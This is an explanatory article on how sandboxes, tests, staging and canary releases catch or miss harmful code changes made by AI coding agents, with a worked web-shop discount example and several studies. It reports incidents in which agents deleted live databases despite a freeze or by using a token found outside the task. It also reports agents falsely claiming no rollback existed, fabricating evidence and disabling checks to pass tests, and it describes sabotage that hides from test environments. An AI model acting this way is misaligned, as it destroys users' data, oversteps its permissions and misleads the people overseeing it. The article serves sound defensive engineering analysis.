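# Can pre-production environments catch harmful changes made by coding agents?

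## How an agent's change reaches production and what it takes to catch a harmful one

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and tests, and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Companies that use coding agents mostly send these changes through checks they built for human programmers. A change runs first in isolation, then in a copy of the real system, then on a small share of live traffic, and finally everywhere. The checks exist because changing a working system is a common way to break it. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a handbook chapter on releasing software, new versions and new configuration trigger most of the company's incidents.

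Production is the system that real users depend on. A harmful change is one to code, configuration or data that causes damage there, whether by mistake or by design. Whether a check stops such a change depends on what the check exposes it to and what somebody looks at during the check. Both are easier to judge by following one small change all the way to production.

### A discount rule on its way to the customer

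A web shop wants to take 15 percent off every order above 100 euros. Some customers also hold percentage vouchers, so the shop adds the percentages together and caps the total reduction at 30 percent. It gives the job to a coding agent, whose code adds the 15 percent twice when an order has a voucher. A customer with a 200-euro basket and a 5 percent voucher should pay 160 euros but pays 140, because the code calculates a 35 percent reduction and the cap lowers it to 30.

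The agent writes the rule in a sandbox, an isolated workspace where it can edit and run code without access to live systems. It tries a few baskets of its own choosing and gets sensible prices. Automated tests then run the code on fixed inputs and compare each result with an expected one. A test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. Here it is a list of expected prices, which the agent itself may have written. If no test combines the discount with a voucher, every test passes.

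The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the shared code. A colleague or another AI system reads the changed lines, without running the code, and approves them or asks for corrections. Some teams let the agent act on its own only up to this stage. *The Agent That Never Merges* (Hutchison, 2026) describes a pipeline at the company Vycari that sorts incoming issues, plans the work and builds it overnight, but never merges the result.

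After the merge, the change goes to staging, a copy of the production system without real users. The whole shop runs there, with a stand-in for the payment company, and a script places orders. Google's engineers advise against releasing to everyone straight after staging, because test environments never match production exactly and tests rarely cover every scenario. Some defects will get through, and an instant release would deliver them to all users.

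The shop therefore makes a canary release. For a limited time, it sends a small part of its live traffic to the new version and compares the results with those of the control group, the part of production still running the old version. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, lists several ways to pick the first users: drawing a random sample, starting with the company's own employees or selecting by customer profile. In the article's example, Facebook ran several canaries in a row. Only employees saw the first, which had every feature flag on (a feature flag is a switch that turns deployed code on or off without a new release).

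If the canary looks healthy, the shop begins a progressive rollout. It releases the rule in growing steps, say one country after another, with a health check between steps. The soak time is how long the team watches a change at one step before moving it to the next. The durations below are typical but vary a good deal between companies.

| Step | What the code runs on | Time | What the team measures | Who bears the harm if the code fails |
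|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A few inputs of the agent's choosing, invented data, one machine | Minutes to hours | Error messages, test results | Nobody, if the isolation holds |
| Automated tests | A fixed list of inputs, small made-up data sets | Minutes | Match between actual and expected results | Nobody |
| Review | Nothing: a reader sees the changed lines | Minutes to days | The reader's judgement | Nobody |
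| Staging | Scripted orders, copied or artificial data, stand-ins for outside services, light load | Hours to days | Errors, speed, whole purchases from basket to receipt | The team, in lost time |
| Canary | Real orders and live data, a few percent of traffic | Minutes to hours | Errors and speed against the control group | Customers in the canary |
| Progressive rollout | Real orders, a growing share up to all of them | Hours to weeks | The same, plus complaints and business figures | Every customer reached so far |

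A canary runs in production and serves real customers, although people often describe the whole sequence as testing before release. Only the sandbox, the automated tests and staging run a change before it can hurt anyone outside the team. The canary limits the damage. In Google's example, a fault that would break 20 percent of requests after a full release breaks only 1 percent when the new version receives 5 percent of traffic.

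The double discount could pass through all six steps without the shop noticing. Google's chapter uses a similar service as its example, a small web application that handles data such as product prices. Its engineers choose the web server's return codes, which report success or failure, and its response time as probably the best measures for a canary of that service. An order with the wrong discount returns a success code at normal speed, so the canary and the control group would look the same on both measures.

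### The conditions for a catch

The reach-infect-propagate-reveal model is a standard account in software testing research of why a test can run faulty code and still pass. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (Li and Offutt, 2017) set it out by extending an older three-part model. A test catches a fault only if four things happen. An input has to reach the faulty lines. Running them has to infect the program's internal state, meaning that some stored value becomes wrong. The wrong value has to propagate to something visible from outside, such as a price on a receipt. Finally, the oracle, which is the part of the test that judges the output, has to reveal the error by checking that part of the output and identifying it as wrong.

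A fault can go unnoticed at any of these points. An order without a voucher never reaches the double discount. Even when the faulty code runs, infection may not follow, because faulty code often computes the right value by luck. For example, a line that adds two numbers instead of multiplying them gives the correct answer for two and two. The shop's cap shows how propagation can fail. A customer with a 20 percent voucher should get 35 percent off, which the cap cuts to 30. The faulty code computes 50 percent, which the cap also cuts to 30, so the customer is charged the right price. Finally, a test that checks only whether the order went through won't detect a wrong price.

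Test designers need to treat infection and propagation separately, but someone judging a release can combine them into one condition, misbehaviour that is visible from outside. That leaves three conditions: an input reaches the faulty code, the code visibly misbehaves, and a person or tool measures the misbehaviour. Measuring includes recognising the result as wrong, so a wrong price that is logged accurately but never compared with anything does not count. Release checks need a fourth condition, that all of this happens before the canary or staging run ends. The testing model leaves this out because it treats a test as a single run with a result at the end, rather than a period of observation.

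A canary's short run limits what it can detect. *Canary Release* warns against also using a canary to compare two product designs, partly because the comparison can need days of data to reach statistical significance, while teams want a canary to finish in minutes or hours. A shop that watched average revenue per order to catch the double discount could have the same problem. The average would fall, but the canary could end before anyone could tell the drop from noise.

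Since a catch needs all four conditions, its probability is a product:

P(catch) = P(reach) × P(misbehave, given reach) × P(measure, given misbehaviour) × P(in time, given measurement)

Each factor is the chance of one condition given that all the earlier ones hold. *PIE*, a 1992 paper by Jeffrey Voas, uses the same decomposition to estimate how likely a given line of a program is to hide a fault, with execution, infection and propagation as the factors. Multiplying four separate averages would be correct only if the conditions were independent, and often they are not. For example, if the test script leaves out an unusual kind of order, it is likely that nobody has set up a measurement for it either.

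Suppose the script in staging has an even chance of placing a qualifying order with a voucher. If it does, the price comes out wrong with probability 0.9, the remaining cases being vouchers large enough for the cap to hide the error. Someone or something compares the price with the correct one with probability 0.6, and the comparison arrives before the change leaves staging with probability 0.8. Then

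0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216, or about 0.22.

The fault still gets through almost four times in five, even though none of the four numbers looks alarming. Watching staging for longer without changing the script improves only the last factor, and even raising that factor to 1.0 would increase the chance of catching the fault to just 0.27. If the script contains no vouchers, that chance is zero regardless of the other factors.

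Adding measurements is the obvious remedy for the third factor, but Google's engineers recommend perhaps no more than a dozen metrics for a canary. The team has to define what counts as acceptable for each one. Too loose a definition lets bad releases through. Too strict a definition produces false alarms, and the engineers warn that operators may ignore or disable a noisy canary process. A team would therefore have to weigh a check on the correctness of discounts against metrics that catch far more common failures.

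### Harmful changes that can pass every check

Four kinds of harmful change are especially likely to get through, and each undermines the conditions in its own way.

An environment-dependent change behaves well in the sandbox and in staging but badly in production, because production differs in something the code relies on. Suppose the discount turns an order of 101.50 euros into a price of 86.275 euros. The payment stand-in in staging accepts any number, but the real payment company rejects fractions of a cent. More testing in staging could not expose the problem, because it cannot occur there. A canary would probably expose it within minutes, though some purchases would fail.

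A latent bug is a deployed fault that has no effect until something triggers it, such as an input, a data value, a configuration setting, a certain load or a date. If the shop releases the discount rule in June and issues its first vouchers in November, the double discount is a latent bug for five months. A canary in June would serve real customers and use real data but never run the faulty lines.

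In a delayed-effect change, the faulty code starts to act at once, but the harm becomes visible only after the checks have ended. The double discount is an example if vouchers are already in circulation on the day of release. The shop undercharges from the first hour but finds out only when an accountant adds up the month's sales. The same code can therefore be latent in one shop and delayed in another, depending on conditions at release. Catching a latent bug requires test inputs that resemble future use, while catching a delayed effect requires measurements that detect the damage while it is still small.

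A deliberate change is one that its author designed to cause harm and escape notice. The author might be an agent pursuing its own aim, or an agent following instructions that an attacker inserted into its input. In the shop, the change could be a rule that gives one account everything for free. Such a change may use any of the other mechanisms: it can stay inactive when it detects a test environment, wait for a date, or do its damage slowly. For an accidental fault, the 0.5 in the example reflects how often a script happens to include vouchers. But an author who knows the script can choose a trigger that it never includes, which reduces that factor to zero. A team's record of catching ordinary mistakes is therefore poor evidence about its chance of catching sabotage.

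### How much production code agents write

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, provided one of the few figures on human involvement. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, the news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The other 12 percent or so may still have been reviewed, since a person can approve a change without having steered it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds more broadly that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

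AI writes a large and fast-growing share of code at some companies. At Google, it generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by the autumn of 2025, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. This figure, which was soon misreported, measures the share of code written by Claude, not the share of engineers who use agents, as State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* explains. Some individuals rely on AI even more. Boris Cherny, who heads the coding agent Claude Code, had written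 no code himself for more than two months when *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) came out in January.

These counts measure different things. Meta aimed for 55 percent of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" in the last quarter of 2025 (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*), but an agent can assist with a change without writing much of it. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far below Claude's share of the merged code. The shares can differ because an AI system can write nearly all of a program while people still decide what it should do.

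The amount of code to check may matter more than who wrote it. Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to The Decoder. If they still spent the same number of hours on review, each line would get an eighth of the review time, and catching harmful changes would depend more on tests, staging and canaries. Coding agents are also spreading outside AI companies. Anthropic found in a 2026 study of Claude Code use that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

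Some direct evidence suggests that agents' changes need more repair. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects, along with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of attracting a verified later fix. Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its absence, so if 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, about 15 percent of agents' changes would. These faults had all got past whatever tests and review the project had. But a change that needed a fix did not necessarily cause an outage, many of the faults may have been trivial, and agents may have worked on different kinds of task from people. Barnett also found that the same agent supplied 69.6 percent of the verified fixes to agents' changes, so much of the repair work does not fall to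 humans.

Evidence about serious failures is thinner. Few public postmortems, the written accounts engineers usually produce after an outage, state whether a person or an AI system wrote the faulty change. Because AI now writes most new code at some large companies, readers can't infer who wrote the change when a postmortem leaves this out. Most of the large outages with detailed public accounts have not been attributed to an AI agent, and some happened before coding agents existed. These outages are still good evidence about pre-production environments, because a gap in staging, such as a missing type of customer record, is there whether an agent or a human wrote the change. But they cannot show how often agents' changes cause outages, or whether agents' mistakes tend to fall where the checks are weakest. The agent's role is clearer in another group of incidents, in which agents acted directly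 on live systems and so bypassed staging and canary.

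## Sandboxes and the tests run inside them

A sandbox contains the agent, so that a wrong command cannot damage anything real, and gives it a place to run and test its code. A team can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. The web shop's agent could work in a sealed environment and still write the double discount, or it could have excellent tests and a password that lets it delete the customer database.

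### Keeping the agent away from live systems

Containment usually means isolating files, the network and credentials. Credentials are passwords, access tokens and similar items used to prove to another system that a request has permission.

With file isolation, the agent works on a copy of the project, often in a container (a packaged environment with its own file system). A mistaken delete command then destroys only the copy, and the agent can't reach private files elsewhere on the developer's computer. The operating system has to enforce the boundary, because an agent can ignore a written rule. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes an agent that left its permitted folder by using a file path that went up through a parent folder, and then edited source code in a separate project.

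Network isolation cuts the sandbox off from production, so a command aimed at the live database fails and secrets cannot leave the sandbox. But the agent also can't download a library or call an outside service, so a team may have to allow some addresses, each of which is a possible way out of the sandbox.

Credential isolation matters when a sandbox can still reach production. A live database refuses requests without a valid password, so an agent whose sandbox holds only test passwords can do little harm even with an open network. Al Hasan and Biswas also report that an agent debugging an authorization error searched the developer's computer, found secrets in a settings file and put them into a web request, which exposed them in an external service's logs. Any one of the three kinds of isolation would have kept a live secret from leaking.

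Isolation helps less when the task requires access. Another agent in the same collection had to set up Microsoft's Azure cloud services for a 35-megabyte data set, and it chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when a bill for $2,400 arrived. Withholding the cloud credentials would have made the task impossible, but a spending limit would have capped the loss.

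### Three incidents that bypassed every release check

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The database held 1,206 records of executives and almost as many company profiles. By SaaStr's count, the agent had already received eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent, when questioned, wrote that it had run unauthorized commands.

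The commands reached real data because Replit then used one database for both development and the live app, which Lemkin's team had not realized. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some of its queries returned no results. It then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that no rollback was possible. This was false. The team recovered its data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

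Replit responded by automatically separating the development and production databases. According to its documentation, the agent's sessions now connect to the development database, while the published app uses the production one. Replit does this by giving the same setting a different value in each environment. The company also added a mode in which the agent can only plan, but SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is the stronger fix because it protects the data even if the agent ignores an instruction.

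The second incident, at Amazon's cloud division AWS, is disputed. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the Financial Times cited four unnamed people in reporting a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro had decided on its own to delete and recreate an environment.

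Amazon published a correction attributing the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only one service, a tool for analysing cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false. A spokesperson added that Kiro by default asks for authorization before any action, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

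The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the Financial Times described what the agent did and Amazon explained why nothing stopped it. Amazon's statement does not list the commands Kiro ran, so it is unclear whether a person with the same permissions would have made the same choice. Either way, Amazon identified a fault in containment and tightened containment in response, so that access to production now requires review by a second person.

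The April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies, began in staging. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It lacked permission, so it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

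A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds. The backups on the same volume seemed to have gone too, and PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old copy. Customers arrived to collect cars from some rental companies that had no record of who they were. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This fits the events, but a model's after-the-fact explanation of its own action is weak evidence of what caused it.

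*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the company's account. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's programming interface carried it out immediately. Customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through the programming interface had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Crane complained that every token had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway eventually recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reported that Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April.

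This kind of loss can happen without an agent. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume and lost production data, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. At PocketOS, the difference was that the agent searched for a token, and a person fixing a staging problem might well have stopped to think before doing that.

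No release check could have caught any of the three actions, because none of them was a release. A delete command sent straight to production never passes through staging, and it creates no new version for a canary to test. Separate databases, narrower permissions and a delay before deletion would each have helped, probably more than stronger warnings. Discussing a database incident in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) notes that the possible damage depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt doesn't remove any of those abilities.

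### What 547 failure reports contain

Single incidents are weak evidence of which failures are typical. Al Hasan and Biswas looked for patterns in the public issue trackers of 13 AI coding systems, where users report problems. They started with 16,586 reports and kept the 789 that three language models, by vote, identified as concerning safety. Three people then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs. The remaining 547 describe harm during normal use, without an attacker. One report could count under several categories.

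| Category | Reports | Share of 547 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | 40.4% | Ignoring an explicit instruction, such as "only add code" |
| Destructive operation | 134 | 24.5% | Deleting code, data or system files for good |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | Getting around access rules or leaving the permitted workspace |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | Losing track of the project's state or of earlier constraints |
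| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | Claiming an action or investigation without evidence of it |
| Fabrication | 53 | 9.7% | Producing false evidence, such as an invented log |
| Evasive repair | 13 | 2.4% | Hiding an error or failing test instead of fixing the fault |

The words "deception" and "fabrication" refer to what the agent wrote, not to any intention behind it. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the reports, nearly 60 percent, as high or critical severity. Bug fixing and system configuration together accounted for more than 65 percent.

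The reports leave out sessions that went well, so these shares are not failure rates. Users are also more likely to report a deleted project than a clumsy function, so the severity figure is probably too high for failures in general. Bug fixing may lead the list partly because people often use agents for it. The paper claims that the risk of catastrophe grows with an agent's freedom to act, but its limitations section rules out using these data to estimate risk per task. Many reports also come from a few popular tools, especially Claude Code, and they rarely include the model version.

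Most of the frequent categories concern what the agent did while working, but an ordinary test suite examines only the code it produced. A test of the discount rule would not detect that the agent had deleted a neighbouring folder. A sandbox would limit that damage, but it cannot make an agent follow an instruction about files it needs to edit.

### Who knows the right answer?

The sandbox's second purpose is to show whether the code is correct, which requires knowing what the correct output is. A computer can generate a million test inputs in seconds, but a person can work out the correct prices by hand for only a handful of baskets, not for every combination of basket and voucher. The shop could write a second program to calculate the prices, but it would then have to establish that the second program was correct. Software researchers call the difficulty of determining correct outputs the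 test oracle problem.

Some oracles take no effort to write, such as the rule that a program must not crash on an ordinary order, but they do not detect a wrong price.

Coding agents can write tests with expected results as quickly as they write code, but both may come from the same misreading of the request. Suppose the shop means that a basket must exceed 100 euros before any voucher to qualify for the 20 percent discount, while the agent assumes it must still exceed 100 euros afterwards. For a basket of 104 euros with a 5 percent voucher, the shop wants to take off 20 percent and charge 83.20 euros. The agent's code subtracts the voucher, gets 98.80 euros and gives no further discount. Its test also expects 98.80 euros, so it passes.

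Writing more tests from the same reading would not help. If a share s of the faults comes from misread requirements that the tests repeat, and the tests catch a share c of all other faults, then

P(own tests catch a fault) = (1 − s) × c.

With made-up values of 0.4 for s and 0.9 for c, the agent's tests catch 54 percent of faults. If the agent perfectly tested everything it understood, its tests would still catch only 60 percent. The same misreading can also weaken later checks, such as a review by a similar model.

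An agent can also defeat a test directly. It might delete the test, change the expected price or write code that recognises the test's basket and returns the expected number. In one of the reports collected by Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent that had to resolve a mismatch between data types silenced the error by disabling the validation code. The researchers identified "reward exploitation" as a contributing factor in 122 of the 547 reports, using the term to mean chasing a visible sign of success such as a passing test. No attacker is involved, and the agent need not intend harm, because removing a check can be the quickest way to get a passing result.

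### What agents miss when they check themselves

The most detailed measurement comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by the Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026). They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests, each asking for a change that the project's developers had once made. An agent received the requests one at a time. Each request started a new conversation, but the agent's earlier changes stayed in the code.

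The agents worked in a container without network access, where they could freely run code and write tests. A second container held tests taken from the original developers' work, and the agents could not see or edit these tests. The tests ran after each request, and the agent never learned the result. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss when an agent submits a request as finished but the hidden tests for it fail.

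Ten agents completed 95 percent of individual requests on average, but only 51 percent of whole chains ended with code that passed every hidden test, ranging from 39 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. On average, only 39 percent of chains had no miss or broken test at any step. Compounding largely explains that last figure. If each request succeeds independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The 51 percent is higher because in some chains the agent made a mistake but had fixed it by the end.

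However, the agents eventually fixed only 14 to 33 percent of their test failures, depending on the model. They also failed the same request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they built on faulty earlier work than when they built on the developers' code. Their coding style does not explain this gap, because when their earlier work had passed the hidden tests, their success rate was on average only one percentage point lower than on the developers' code.

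Cuadron and Gupta report that the agents' own tests barely lowered the chance of a miss. For all but one model, the most common cause of failure was damage to behaviour the agent had not been asked to change. In the web shop, an agent might add the discount correctly but break gift cards. A test written for the new feature is unlikely to catch that fault.

Asking another model to judge the code did not solve the problem either. Each of the ten models judged 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones for the same requests, and overall their verdicts were right 53 percent of the time. Seven models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, while the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code.

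The experiment is harsher than normal practice in one respect. A human team keeps its tests in the project, so the next developer can run them and see that gift cards have stopped working, but the experiment hid its tests from the agents for all 20 requests. The descriptions given to the agents may also have introduced errors, because a language model wrote them from the hidden tests and could have left something out. The researchers tried to rule this out. They had models attempt every request blind and had three model families compare each description with its tests, but no human had yet reviewed the descriptions. Many of the projects were also small.

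Jarmak reports 1,750 agent runs on 50 tasks. One of the four models submitted work in every trial but solved only 44 percent of its tasks, according to an external oracle. So an agent's decision to submit is poor evidence that it has finished the task. This is consistent with Barnett's finding that agents' merged changes needed verified fixes more often than humans' changes did.

### When the agent also writes the alarms

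A second recent study, *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), examines what an agent chooses to check when it also writes the program. That question matters for sandbox tests too, but the study's checks run after deployment, so its numbers are not miss rates for tests in a sandbox. The researchers had agents write and improve programs in five domains, including arcade games and a simulated web service that adds or removes servers as demand changes. They asked the agents to state the assumptions behind their rules and to add checks that would detect if those assumptions stopped being true.

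The researchers then froze the programs and changed something in the environment, such as the effect of an action or the delay before an observation. A program failed if it lost more than half its original performance. A check missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. For comparison, the researchers tried a one-line rule that raised an alarm when the program's count of successes fell below half its usual level. The results below are for programs written by OpenAI's Codex.

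| Domain | Failures | Missed by the agent's own checks | Missed by the one-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the number of servers | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report from several apps) | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In Seaquest, the miss rate was 59 percent for environmental changes designed without seeing the programs, compared with 39 percent for changes the researchers wrote themselves. The 59 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of the general miss rate of agents' tests, because its 95 percent interval runs from 35 to 80 percent and a few of the changes caused most of the game's failures.

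The comparison with the one-line rule is more informative because it shows that the failures were easy to detect from the outcome, which the agents' checks mostly did not examine. In the three domains where Cao and colleagues report the figure, Codex also repaired at least 90% of the failures its checks had missed once someone called it back. It had not repaired them earlier because the program had given no sign of a problem.

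Codex did much better when told that only a broken check would call it back. The miss rate of newly written programs fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in AppWorld. Three open models still missed 84 to 100 percent with the same information. A team could try something similar in a sandbox by telling the agent that no one else will test the code, but the experiment does not show that this would improve tests written before release.

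### Getting a second opinion on the code

A team can have someone other than the agent write the tests from the requirement, without looking at the agent's code. In the web shop, a colleague who knows what the promotion is for would calculate that the 104-euro basket should cost 83.20 euros. The agent's code would then fail the test, exposing the misreading. The colleague can misread the requirement too, but is less likely to do so in the same way.

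Cuadron and Gupta measured how much such an outside verdict helps. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51 to 59 percent on average, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. But the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. Naming the failing test helped more. For two of the models, naming it once helped about as much as repeating the bare message three times.

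An agent that is told which test failed can fix the fault faster, but it can also write code that satisfies only that test. A sensible compromise would be to show the agent some independent tests and keep others for a final run in an environment it cannot edit. The extra tests take human time, which is scarce when agents produce code many times faster than before.

Differential testing runs the old and new versions of the code on the same inputs and reports where their outputs differ. The old version serves as the oracle, so nobody has to work out expected results by hand. This works best for changes that should leave behaviour alone, such as tidying up code or replacing a library, because any difference is then suspicious. It is also good at catching the accidental damage that was common in the chains of 20 requests. If the agent breaks gift cards while adding a discount, every replayed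 order with a gift card will show the fault.

A change that is supposed to alter behaviour takes more thought to check. The discount rule should change the price of every order above 100 euros, so a plain list of differences would include all of them. The shop can look at the size of each difference instead. Without a voucher, the price of a 200-euro basket falls to 170 euros, a difference of 30. With a 5 percent voucher, the price should fall from 190 to 160 euros, also a difference of 30. The double discount reduces it to 140 euros, a difference of 50. The shop can see that this difference is odd without calculating the right price of every order.

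The misread threshold would be harder to find by comparing versions. For the 104-euro basket with a voucher, the old version and the agent's new version both charge 98.80 euros, although the two prices should differ. The comparison exposes unwanted changes, but it can fail to show that a requested change is missing.

In per-change test generation, a program, typically a language model, reads the lines that have just changed and writes tests for that change alone. A conventional test suite, by contrast, grows slowly and covers situations that people thought of in the past. If the new code refers to vouchers, the generator can create baskets with vouchers even if the existing tests contain none. This raises the chance that an input reaches the fault, which is one of the four conditions for a catch.

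Generating tests does not remove the need for an oracle. The generator can run its tests on the old and new versions of the code and pick out those that pass only on the old one, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a fault or the purpose of the change. A generator that derives the expected prices from the agent's description may repeat the agent's misreading. The poor verdicts of the ten reviewing models suggest that using a different model is not enough to solve this.

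False alarms are the other difficulty, because most changes are harmless. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and that generated tests flag 60 percent of the faulty changes and 10 percent of the good ones. They would flag 30 faulty changes and 95 good ones, so only 24 percent of the alarms would be real. Engineers who must investigate about four alarms to find each fault may soon stop investigating them.

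The team could send the alarms to the agent first, since its time costs less than a person's. Cuadron and Gupta tested something similar with two models by rejecting correct work at random. About 98 percent of the needless repair rounds left the work correct, and rejecting one correct submission in ten reduced the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points. When they rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the benefit of the outside verdict disappeared. Agents apparently tolerate false alarms better than people do, at least when a later test confirms that their repairs have not broken anything.

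## Staging and its differences from production

After the merge, the shop's discount rule runs for the first time alongside the gift cards, the warehouse system and the program that prints receipts. Sandbox tests cover only the interactions that a programmer or an agent thought of. Staging can expose others because the components call each other there. In Increment's *Center stage* (2017), Alice Goldfuss argues for staging because one or two people cannot foresee every interaction between the parts of a system, but they can build a place where those parts interact.

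A clean run in staging is evidence about production only if the two environments are alike in whatever the change depends on. They can differ in scale, data, traffic, outside services, configuration, software versions and accumulated state. For staging to catch a harmful change, the faulty code must run, it must visibly misbehave, the misbehaviour must be measured, and all this must happen in time. Each difference makes at least one of these four conditions less likely to hold.

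### Scale: OpenAI's outage of December 2024

A difference in scale mostly affects the second condition. The faulty code runs in staging, but the system is too small for it to misbehave. *Scalability Bugs* (Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues, 2017) collects 38 bugs of this kind from seven large storage and data-processing systems. One was in Cassandra, a database that spreads its data over many machines. Adding 50 machines to a cluster of 50 went smoothly, but after 200 were added to a cluster of 200, machines began to mark working neighbours as dead. The time needed to redistribute the data grew with the cube of the number of machines, so going from 100 machines to 400 multiplied it by 64.

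OpenAI had a failure of this type on 11 December 2024. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* explains that the company runs hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers it, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running models. To monitor the clusters better, engineers released a telemetry service that collected measurements from the control planes. Its configuration made every machine send resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, and these requests used more resources in larger clusters.

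If the load from one request is proportional to the number of machines, the total load from N machines is proportional to N². OpenAI does not give the sizes of its clusters, but suppose staging had 50 machines and a production cluster had 2,000. With 40 times as many machines, production would have 1,600 times the load.

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 December | The service runs in a staging cluster without problems |
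| 11 December, 2:23 pm | Engineers merge the change, which starts the release |
| 2:51 to 3:20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3:13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 pm | Customers notice the first effects; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 pm | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 pm | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
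| 7:38 pm | The last cluster recovers |

The data plane can mostly keep working when its control plane fails. But OpenAI's services found each other through DNS, a directory of network addresses, which needed the control plane. Each machine cached recent addresses, so services could still connect until those entries expired over the next 20 minutes. The rollout took 29 minutes. If it went at a steady pace and the first control planes failed immediately, the change had reached about two thirds of the clusters before the first caches were empty.

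Before the release, the engineers also failed to check how much load the telemetry service would put on the control planes, although they did check how much processor time and memory it would use. During the rollout, they monitored the health of the services, which the caches kept running, and paid too little attention to the health of the clusters. The alerts came seven minutes before the rollout ended. By then, the engineers could not simply remove the telemetry service, because they needed the control planes it had overloaded to do so. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests and adding capacity at the same time.

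A staging cluster as large as the largest production cluster would probably have exposed the fault, but running a thousand-machine cluster costs thousands of dollars an hour, according to a developer quoted by Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues. A cheaper check would have been to measure the control plane's load in two small clusters of different sizes and see how quickly it grew. That works only if someone thinks to measure the right quantity and its growth is already visible at small sizes. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues propose packing hundreds of simulated machines onto one real one and replacing heavy calculations with pauses of the same length. This method suits faults in heavy calculations, which made up 47 percent of their sample.

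A canary might not have helped much either. According to *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, even a canary with production traffic cannot prevent problems that occur only under full load. OpenAI promised to release all infrastructure configuration in phases and to monitor clusters as well as services. It also planned to release bad changes on purpose to test whether its systems would detect and reverse them.

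### Data, traffic and outside services

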